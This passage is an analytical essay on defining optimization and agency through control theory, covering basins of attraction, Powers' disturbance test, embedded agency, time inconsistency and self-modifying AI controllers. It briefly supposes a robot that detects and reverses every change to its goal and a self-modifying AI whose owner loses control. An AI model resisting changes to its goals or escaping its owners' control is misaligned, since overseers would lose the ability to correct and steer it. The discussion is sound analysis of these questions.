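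The same equation limits how long the system can stay away from the target. If every step outside some region around the target costs at least c > 0, the system can take at most V(x)/c steps there, because more steps would cost more than V(x). If such a c exists for every region, however small, the basin includes every state with finite cost-to-go.

If the cost doesn't penalize being away from the target, an optimal controller may have no basin. *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2017) considers a state that grows by a fixed factor at each step unless the controller pushes it back, where the only cost is the square of the push. Doing nothing has zero cost, so it is optimal, and the state grows without bound. If the factor is 2, the lowest-cost linear controller that brings the state to 0 halves it at every step, for a total cost of 3x² from starting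 state x. Adding even a tiny penalty on squared distance from 0 gives doing nothing an infinite total cost, so the optimal policy jumps to something very close to this controller.

Discounting future costs can also remove the basin of attraction. Long and colleagues give an example with the same doubling state, where the cost at each step is x² + u² and counts γ times as much as the cost at the step before. The optimal controller brings the state to 0 only if γ is more than 1/3. When γ is 1/4, the state grows by 22% per step, because the cost of letting it grow comes too late to matter much. This controller is a perfect optimizer by the standards of control theory but not an optimizing system by Flint's definition, at least if the target is 0.

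With discounting, the cost-to-go may no longer be a Lyapunov function even when the system is stable. Long and colleagues therefore add a correction to the cost-to-go and require only that a weighted average of the corrected function's values over the next several steps be lower than its current value. They use this method to certify the stability of controllers trained by reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks.

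### From a basin back to a cost

An optimal controller usually has a basin, but a system with a basin need not be a controller. Imagine a ball sliding down a valley through thick oil, so that its velocity is minus the slope of the valley. If f(x) is the height at x and ∇f is the slope, the ball moves at velocity −∇f(x). Chen, Georgiou and Pavon (2025), in *Gradient Flows as Optimal Controlled Evolutions*, prove that this motion is optimal for a controller that can choose any velocity u, with running cost

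½|∇f(x)|² + ½|u|²

and a final cost equal to the final height. We can prove it by completing the square. The running cost equals ½|u + ∇f|² − u·∇f. Over the whole path, the term −u·∇f adds up to the starting height minus the final height, and the final height cancels against the final cost. The total is therefore

f(x₀) + the sum over time of ½|u + ∇f|².

The controller can't change the starting height f(x₀), so its best choice is u = −∇f, which is how the ball moves. The cost-to-go is the ball's height.

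This cost function was made from the shape of the valley, so it adds nothing to what we knew about the ball. Chen and colleagues say the result at first seems of limited use for much the same reason, although they expect it to help in analysing optimization methods. Kalman's inverse problem avoided such answers only by restricting which cost functions were allowed. Without such a restriction, neither stability nor optimality for some cost function can distinguish a ball from an agent.

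We can distinguish them by building a ridge across the valley, which traps the ball in a new dip but doesn't stop Flint's robot. A controller penalized at every moment for its height above the lowest point would accumulate an infinite penalty if it stayed in the dip forever, so it does better to climb out with a finite effort. *Non-Convex Global Optimization as an Optimal Stabilization Problem* (2025) treats the search for the lowest points of a landscape as a control problem, and proves that optimal and nearly optimal paths that start near those points stay near them.

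### Bottle caps and livers

Under some definitions, a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, gives two counterexamples. A bottle cap keeps far more water in a bottle than would stay there without it, but it is only a rigid object that someone designed for the purpose. Filan's liver raises Filan's bank balance, since a person without a liver can't earn money, but the liver doesn't seem to be optimizing the balance.

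Flint replies that the bottle cap fails the new definition. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If the basin also includes water outside the bottle, the cap still fails because it doesn't bring that water back. A reader of Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, with manufacturing arms, that was determined to stay on its bottle. It would do the same job as an ordinary cap but against a much wider range of opposition, which is what Flint means by robustness.

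Flint's reply about the liver is that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that we can't generally ask which part is doing the optimizing, just as we can't ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. But Flint dismisses the question too early, because Flint's own third scale suggests an answer. If a surgeon replaced the liver with a healthy one from somebody who didn't care about money, the patient would still try to earn money, whereas some changes to the patient's brain would change the goal.

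Filan later found a counterexample of the opposite kind, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose you are playing Go well and trying to win, and a master stands behind you, ready to take over if you play badly or disappear. Your side would be more likely to win without you, but you are clearly not optimizing to lose. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case. The definition counts the game as an optimizing system because your side recovers from bad moves. But it would also count the game as one if you played at random and relied on the master, so it doesn't show that you are the one optimizing.

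The size of the target is also a problem for the definition. The universe is moving toward maximum disorder, but nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder. Flint therefore calls the universe at most an extremely weak optimizing system. Judging strength this way requires counting configurations, and the count depends on how we describe the system. If a program begins by setting a thousand bits of memory to 0, including those bits in the description makes the basin 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger and leaves the target the same size. The program then appears to be a far stronger optimizer, although it does nothing more useful.

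### Disturbing a variable to see what happens

A thermostat and the room it heats are an optimizing system by Flint's definition. The psychologist William Powers thought much of what people and animals do works the same way. *Control blindness* illustrates his theory with a shower. You compare the temperature you feel with the temperature you want, and turn the tap until they match.

Powers proposed a test for finding out which variable a system controls. As *To Mix or Not To Mix?* describes it, you guess the variable, disturb it, and watch whether the system removes the effect of the disturbance. If it does, this supports the guess. If it doesn't, you make another guess.

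We can put numbers on the test. Suppose a heater raises a room's temperature by k degrees for every degree that the room is below the dial setting r. If the room would otherwise be at temperature T₀, and a disturbance would change that by d, the temperature settles at

T = (T₀ + d + kr) / (1 + k).

When k is 9, an open window that would cool the unheated room by 5 degrees cools this room by only 0.5 degrees. In general, feedback divides the effect of a disturbance by 1 + k.

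*When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) adds a second sign to look for, an output that varies in just the way needed to cancel the disturbance, as the heater's does here. The disturbance also has to be small and slow enough for the system to handle. If the heater is already at full power, opening the window will make the room colder whether or not the system is controlling its temperature.

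The test can reveal control in behaviour that looks like a simple reaction. When a doctor taps the tendon below your knee, your leg kicks. *Living Control Systems* attributes the kick to the thigh muscle resisting a change in how far it is stretched.

The variable a system controls may not be the one we care about. If we hold a lamp near a thermostat's sensor, the heater turns down and the room gets colder. The thermostat keeps the sensor's reading constant, which keeps the room warm only while the reading matches the room's temperature. Powers therefore described behaviour as the control of perception.

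*Ensoul* (2023) states the hypothesis being tested as a prediction that the disturbance will have less than its usual effect. The result depends on what we count as the usual effect. A marble in a bowl moves less when pushed than a marble on a flat floor, so it passes the test if we compare it with the marble on the floor, but fails if we compare it with how far we calculate a marble in a bowl should move. This is the baseline problem again, because choosing the usual effect means choosing which parts of the system to leave out.

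### Selection and control

The square-root program and the thermostat both have basins, but they seem to optimize in different ways, which Demski's *Selection vs Control* calls selection and control. A selection process can try any option, find out how good it is, and try another, and only its final choice matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a search method that keeps testing new candidate solutions. A control process gets only one path, and every decision along it matters. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which can't go back and try a different route.

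The difference between selection and control affects how we measure optimization. A selection process has explicit options, so we can compare the selected option with a random one, whereas for a controller we have to imagine the paths it did not take.

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally among possible outputs or plans, using an explicitly represented objective. This excludes bottle caps, but also thermostats, plants and probably guided missiles, which may model the target's position but calculate their course with a formula instead of searching. A chess program is a controller, because it has to play each game well, but it also searches through many possible moves before making one.

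Dynamic programming makes it hard to define an optimizer by its internal search. A computer has to compare the options to fill in a table of the best action in every state, but a walker that follows the finished table only looks up its next step. A second walker that redid the whole calculation before each step would behave in exactly the same way, so it would reach the target equally often and recover equally well from a push. Yet only the second walker would be an optimizer if we required internal search. The engineer's regulator is like the first walker, since it multiplies the displacement by 0.618, a number somebody found by solving the optimization problem beforehand.

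The distinction is still useful. If we move the target, the walker that recalculates can adapt, while the other needs a new table. But an observer can see this difference only by changing the task.

Demski tried several ways to make the distinction exact and was not satisfied with any of them. One was that only the final result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. Evolution by natural selection is a counterexample, since every result seems to matter in it. Demski also considered that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. The chess program fits this view well, because we can analyse its search for a move as selection and its play against an opponent as control.

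### Changing the target

Retargetability is Flint's most promising candidate for what separates agents from other stable systems. If someone reverses a sign in the robot's code, the robot will work just as hard to get the ball to the highest point in the valley. No microscopic change to a ball without the robot would have this effect. Flint suggests only that such changes may point to something like the concept of an agent.

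The heated room is both easy to retarget and robust to disturbances. When k is 9, turning the dial up by 5 degrees warms the room by 4.5, whereas a disturbance of the same size changes its temperature by only 0.5. A marble in a shallow dish can't be both. A slight tilt of the dish moves the marble's resting place, but so does a slight steady push, and making the dish steeper reduces both effects equally. We could move the resting place by sliding the whole dish, but we would have to slide it as far as we wanted the marble to go. Turning the dial takes hardly any work, because it only directs power that the heater gets from elsewhere.

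In control theory, the dial is an input to the larger system, and retargetability is the range of final states we can reach by using that input. We can therefore measure it in bits. A dial that runs from 10 to 30 degrees in half-degree steps has 41 settings. If each setting reliably leads to a different temperature, the dial can transmit log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits, to the later state of the room. This is the empowerment of whoever holds the dial, and it doesn't measure the thermostat's own options.

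Retargetability therefore separates thermostats from marbles but not agents from thermostats. We could require more possible targets, since a robot that can put a vase anywhere in a house has far more than 41, but any threshold would be arbitrary.

The criterion can also exclude systems that should count. Suppose a robot stores its goal in three places and follows whichever version at least two of them agree on. Changing one copy has no effect, so the robot is less retargetable than one that stores a single copy, but it is no less of an agent. A robot that detected and reversed every change to its goal would be more robust but not retargetable at all, so an agent can lose on one of Flint's scales by gaining on another.

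Kosoy's review instead proposes defining agency as optimization plus learning. An agent should be able to steer many environments without being told in advance which one it is in. Otherwise, Kosoy argues, a definition meant to identify dangerous AI would also cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which are different risks and need different solutions.

We can test for this by changing how the controls work. If we swap the wires to a building's heater and air conditioner, an ordinary thermostat will keep cooling a cold room. A controller that learns would detect the temperature moving the wrong way and reverse its response. Flint's definition distinguishes the two controllers, since the wiring is part of the system's configuration and swapping it is one more disturbance to recover from. But the definition gives no reason to treat that recovery as more important than recovery from an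 open window. The wiring test also works on the robot that guards its goal, because the test doesn't change that goal.

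## The assumed boundary between controller and environment

To swap a thermostat's wires, we have to know where the thermostat ends and the heater begins. Control theory takes this boundary as given, along with the actions that cross it. It also assumes that the environment responds to those actions and not to the rule that chose them. Usually, it assumes that the rule stays fixed while the controller runs.

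### Redrawing the boundary

Suppose the walker's goal is to end as far right as possible, and it always commands its motor to step right, but the motor goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. If we count the motor as part of the walker, the walker steps right with probability 3/4, whereas if we count the motor as part of the environment, the walker always takes the best action it has.

| Measure | Motor inside the boundary | Motor outside the boundary |
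|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed | 1/2 | 1 |
| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness | 0.57 bits | 3 bits |
| Empowerment over one step | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |

Treating the motor as part of the environment makes the walker look more goal-directed and closer to optimal, but less able to affect its own position. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power doesn't change in this case, because a coin-flip command sent through this motor still produces a coin-flip step.

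In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that every part of the usual definition of agency depends on a choice like this. By that definition, an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to what it senses. One arbitrary choice, discussed earlier, is what counts as a meaningful goal. To illustrate the choice of boundary, they borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, we can draw a learning program's boundary around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and its optimal policy can depend on which we choose.

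Whether a system originates its actions depends on which causes we include. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does "fall", but the energy came from outside the wall. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule for producing that output never does. Abel and colleagues call a full set of such choices a reference frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

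*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But speed also depends on a frame of reference, and a car's speed relative to the road is still a fact. Likewise, each column of the table is a fact about the walker, given the boundary. Unlike speed, however, agency has no known formula for converting a measurement from one boundary to another.

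### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water as well as a closed valve, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

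Their simplest example is a mouse between two squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but because of ice it goes where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left 30%. If the cheese were usually on the left, or the ice usually made the mouse slip the wrong way, the best choice would be left.

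An experimenter who doesn't know which part is the agent can find out in two stages:

1. List the variables, here the choice, the mouse's position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism, which determines how it depends on the others. Change one mechanism at a time, give the system a chance to learn about the change, and see which other mechanisms respond. The rule behind the choice responds to changes in the ice and the cheese. The ice doesn't respond to anything.
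2. Cut some of the connections and repeat. If getting the cheese no longer depends on position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so position was only a means to an end. The mouse responds to changes in where the cheese is even though nothing further depends on the cheese, so the cheese is the goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal under assumptions that include two demanding ones: the agents choose optimally after every change, and the experimenter can impose any mechanism. No real animal or AI system meets the first assumption exactly.

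The definition avoids two weaknesses they find in *Agents and Devices*, which looks for behaviour that can be described more briefly in terms of a goal. That method can't shorten the description of a single yes-or-no choice, and it may classify the rock as an agent because it considers only what a system actually does.

An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent on this definition, because it doesn't adapt to swapped wires. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the trained policy is fixed but training in a changed environment would have produced a different one. Kenton and colleagues consider this important, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. The boundary may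 therefore have to include a process that ended before observation began.

Someone still has to choose the variables for the procedure. Many learning systems have a critic, which predicts the reward of each action, and an actor, which acts on those predictions. With all the variables included, the procedure finds two agents, one whose objective is to act on the critic's predictions and one whose objective is to make accurate predictions. Without the critic's variables, it finds a single agent whose objective is reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate. A diagram that mistakenly treated only the critic as an agent would suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

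The opposite errors also occur. *Discovering Agents* identifies a person and a robot that share a goal as one agent. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse's world, the paper's method identifies the mouse's position as its goal. The paper therefore supports the claim that agency depends on the frame, but it also shows how much we can settle by experiment once we have chosen a frame. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this work to define "functional agency", which requires a model of how actions relate to outcomes.

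### A controller made of the same parts as its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. The game receives only button presses and Alexei receives only pictures, so the boundary between them is clear. He can hold the whole game in mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an exact model of it. She is made of the same parts as everything else, so the world can change her, and it may contain copies of her.

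Control theory describes Alexei's situation, and so does AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI's hypotheses include every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself, so none of those environments could contain it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI also assumes that events in the environment can't overwrite its policy. The paper studies a variant that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations.

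An agent that is part of the world has difficulty even comparing actions. The Bellman equation requires the result of every action, including those the controller won't take. A control problem specifies these results in advance as p(x′|x,u). An agent that has to work them out from its knowledge of the world may also be able to predict its own choice. If it is certain that it won't take an action, then the probability of any result given that action is 0/0. This resembles the baseline problem, in which an observer has to imagine the world without the agent, except that here the agent has to imagine itself acting differently.

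Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent reasoning by logical proof can do worse. In their example, the agent can take $5 or $10. It looks for proofs of what each choice would earn, takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 earns more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

1. If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5.
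2. P is then true. Its second half counts as true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic a false condition implies anything.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much about itself.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

An agent that searches for long enough will therefore find the proof and take the $5, and searching longer won't correct the mistake. Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, since the program takes the $10 by default and needs a proof to take the $5. In a version that treats the two options more equally, the agent's choice depends on which proof it finds first.

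Engineers avoid having to find the boundary between controller and environment by giving the controller a list of actions and their effects. We can do the same for an embedded agent with a Cartesian frame, which is a table with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each way the environment could be, and the resulting world in each cell. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses Cartesian frames because they separate the agent from its environment while keeping the agent part of the world. We can draw many such tables for the same world, so a frame can describe a boundary, but we need some other way to choose it.

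### When people anticipate the rule

Kydland and Prescott (1977) concluded in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that optimal control does not work for economic planning when people form accurate expectations, though they had originally hoped to show that it does. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them.

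Suppose the houses are worth 2 to their owners if the government builds dams, and the dams cost the public 4. Without dams, flooding leaves the owners with a loss of 3. The total for society is then 0 without houses, −2 with houses and dams, and −3 with houses and no dams.

Dynamic programming starts with the last decision. If there are houses, the government should build dams, because −2 is better than −3. The owners can predict this, so they build houses, and society gets −2. If the government instead followed a rule of never building dams, nobody would build houses, and society would get 0. Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented something, it is best to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expect this have less reason to invent.

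Kydland and Prescott stress that the government takes the whole future into account at every decision. It still goes wrong, because its later decision affects an earlier one that somebody else makes. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best at the start stops being the best one to follow later.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is a similar case in philosophy. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and has otherwise left the box empty. An open box holds $1,000. You can take the closed box or both boxes.

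Both cases break the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. People build houses on the empty plain or not depending on what the government would do later, and the predictor fills the box or not depending on how you would choose. We would have to replace p(x′|x,u) with p(x′|x,u,π), where π is the controller's policy. Working backwards then fails, because it finds the best action in each state without considering how the policy affects the chance of reaching that state.

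Decision theorists disagree about what to do in such cases:

- Evidential decision theory compares what you should expect on learning that you took each action. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so you should take one.
- Causal decision theory considers only what the action brings about. The contents of the box are already settled, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever they are.
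- Policy-level theories, such as Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, choose the rule with the best average result, including the effects of other people predicting the rule. They recommend taking one box.

The evidential theory and the policy-level theories give different answers in the flood plain case, because once the government can see the houses, it knows they exist.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Houses already on the flood plain |
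|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Take one box | Build the dams |
| Causal | Take both | Build the dams |
| Policy-level | Take one box | Don't build them |

Never building dams is an unattractive recommendation because it leaves people's houses to flood, but it is still the better rule if people sometimes predict it wrongly. If they are wrong 1% of the time, it gives society −0.03 on average, compared with −1.98 for building dams whenever there are houses. It remains better as long as people predict correctly more than 60% of the time. This fits Kydland and Prescott's remark that partly predictable policy is enough to invalidate the use of optimal control.

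The boundary is also unclear when the predictor is a copy of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot should act as if it were steering a second robot that runs the same program and has had the same experiences. Ordinary control theory applies if we draw the boundary around both robots, because there is then one controller whose decision has two effects. If we draw it around only one, the other robot is an environment that responds to the controller's rule.

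### The control theorist's reply

Control theorists had met this problem before Kydland and Prescott. Chatelain and Ralf (2020) report in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* that the electrical engineers Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz showed in 1973 that Bellman's principle can fail when a leader announces a plan and a follower responds to it. An economist who heard Kydland speak in 1975 recalled that a control engineer in the audience reacted by saying, "no problem – you just have to treat it like a game theory problem".

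One solution is to add variables to the state. Sargent and Yang's *Ramsey Plan for Calvo's Model* (2024) adds an inflation rate that the government has promised, and the Bellman equation then works again. QuantEcon's *Optimal Taxation with State-Contingent Debt*, a lecture from an online economics course, adds variables that summarize how people respond to a tax plan. For the flood plain, the state could record whether the government has banned dams. Passing the ban at the start leads to 0 and not passing it leads to −2, so ordinary dynamic programming now recommends the ban. This works only if the ban is binding. If a later government can freely repeal it, people will ignore it and build.

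Another solution is to optimize over whole policies at the start. QuantEcon's *Stackelberg Plans* describes a leader who chooses an entire sequence of decisions once and for all. An optimal policy still makes sense when results depend on the policy, because we can compare the average result of each one. But we lose the recursion that made the search manageable. With two actions in each situation, the walker's six situations allow 64 policies, but a hundred situations would allow about 10³⁰. Kydland and Prescott add that the best policy may have to be random, which is never necessary in a game against nature.

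Chatelain and Ralf therefore argue that it is an overstatement to say control theory can't apply to economic planning. Their case is convincing where the government can commit itself. *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time Inconsistent Problems* (2016) calls this precommitment and contrasts it with consistent planning, in which each decision is the best one given that later decisions will be made in the same way. In the flood plain example, precommitment gives 0 and consistent planning gives −2. The problem also disappears if nobody responds to announcements, as in one of the two settings that *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) considers.

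Neither solution covers the disputed case, in which someone must choose after the prediction without having committed beforehand. Even causal decision theory implies that, before the prediction, it is worth paying to bind yourself to taking one box.

We can't always measure how well a policy optimizes by judging it one step at a time. When a government refuses dams to the few people who build by mistake, each refusal loses 1 compared with the best action from that point. A step-by-step test would count every refusal as an error and count none against a government that always provides the dams, even though the policy of refusing does far better.

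### Controllers that change themselves

The remaining assumption is that the controller's rule stays fixed. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) considers AI systems that can alter their own rules while running, and defines agency as the authority to do so. Under this definition, a system that runs without help but can't alter its rule has autonomy but not agency.

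| Level | What the system can change while it runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Its memory and the parameters of its control law |
| 3 | Which of several ready-made strategies or tools it uses |
| 4 | How its parts are connected, for example by adding a planner |
| 5 | Its objectives, and the design built around them |

These levels don't measure optimization. A chess program that never changes is at level 1 however well it plays, while a program that picked new objectives at random would be at level 5.

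Eslami and Yu focus mainly on stability. Disturbances die out at rate γ when the controller doesn't change itself. Adapting parameters, waiting for tools to respond and switching between strategies each reduce this rate, and the system is certain to settle if the result is still positive. In one simulation, γ was 0.609 per second and the three reductions were 0.120, 0.075 and 0.197, which left 0.217, and the system settled. With faster adaptation, longer delays and more frequent switching, the reductions totalled 5.27 and the system diverged.

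Both control laws in the simulation were stable on their own. With no delay or adaptation, the theory guarantees stability if switches are at least 1.3 seconds apart on average, and the simulated system became unstable close to that threshold. A controller that always switches to whichever strategy looks best at the moment can therefore destabilize a system that any one of its strategies would have kept stable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that its constants may be hard to estimate for a controller built on a language model.

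As printed, the conditions of their theorem for the highest levels cannot be met, because they require a Lyapunov function that is positive whenever the parameters or objectives differ from zero but shrinks toward zero while they are held fixed. We can repair the theorem by letting the function depend only on the physical system and the controller's memory. Even then, it covers only objectives that all bring the system to rest at the same point, so it does not apply to a controller that chooses a new destination, which is the most worrying thing a level-5 system could do.

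A controller's level also depends on how we divide the system into state and policy. If we count the parameters and objectives as part of the state, and count the procedure for revising them as the policy, a level-5 controller becomes a level-1 controller with a larger state.

When a machine sets its own objectives, we also have to ask whose control we are measuring. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It separates the entity that sets the goals from the system that achieves them, and allows the two to overlap to any degree. With a thermostat, a person sets the temperature and the device maintains it. A level-5 controller does some of both, so it could be fully in control when measured by its own goals while its owner has lost control.

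The enlarged state lets us treat a change of objective as an action and evaluate it by the present objective. Suppose a walker that wants to end as far right as possible could press a button that would make it want to end as far left as possible. After pressing it, the walker would finish at −3 instead of +3, a loss of 6 by its present objective, so the best policy is never to press it. Eslami and Yu's equations don't include this check, because they define the new objective as a function of the information the controller has. The check requires the controller to predict what its changed self would do, which is difficult for an agent like Emmy, who can't store an exact model of a world that includes her.
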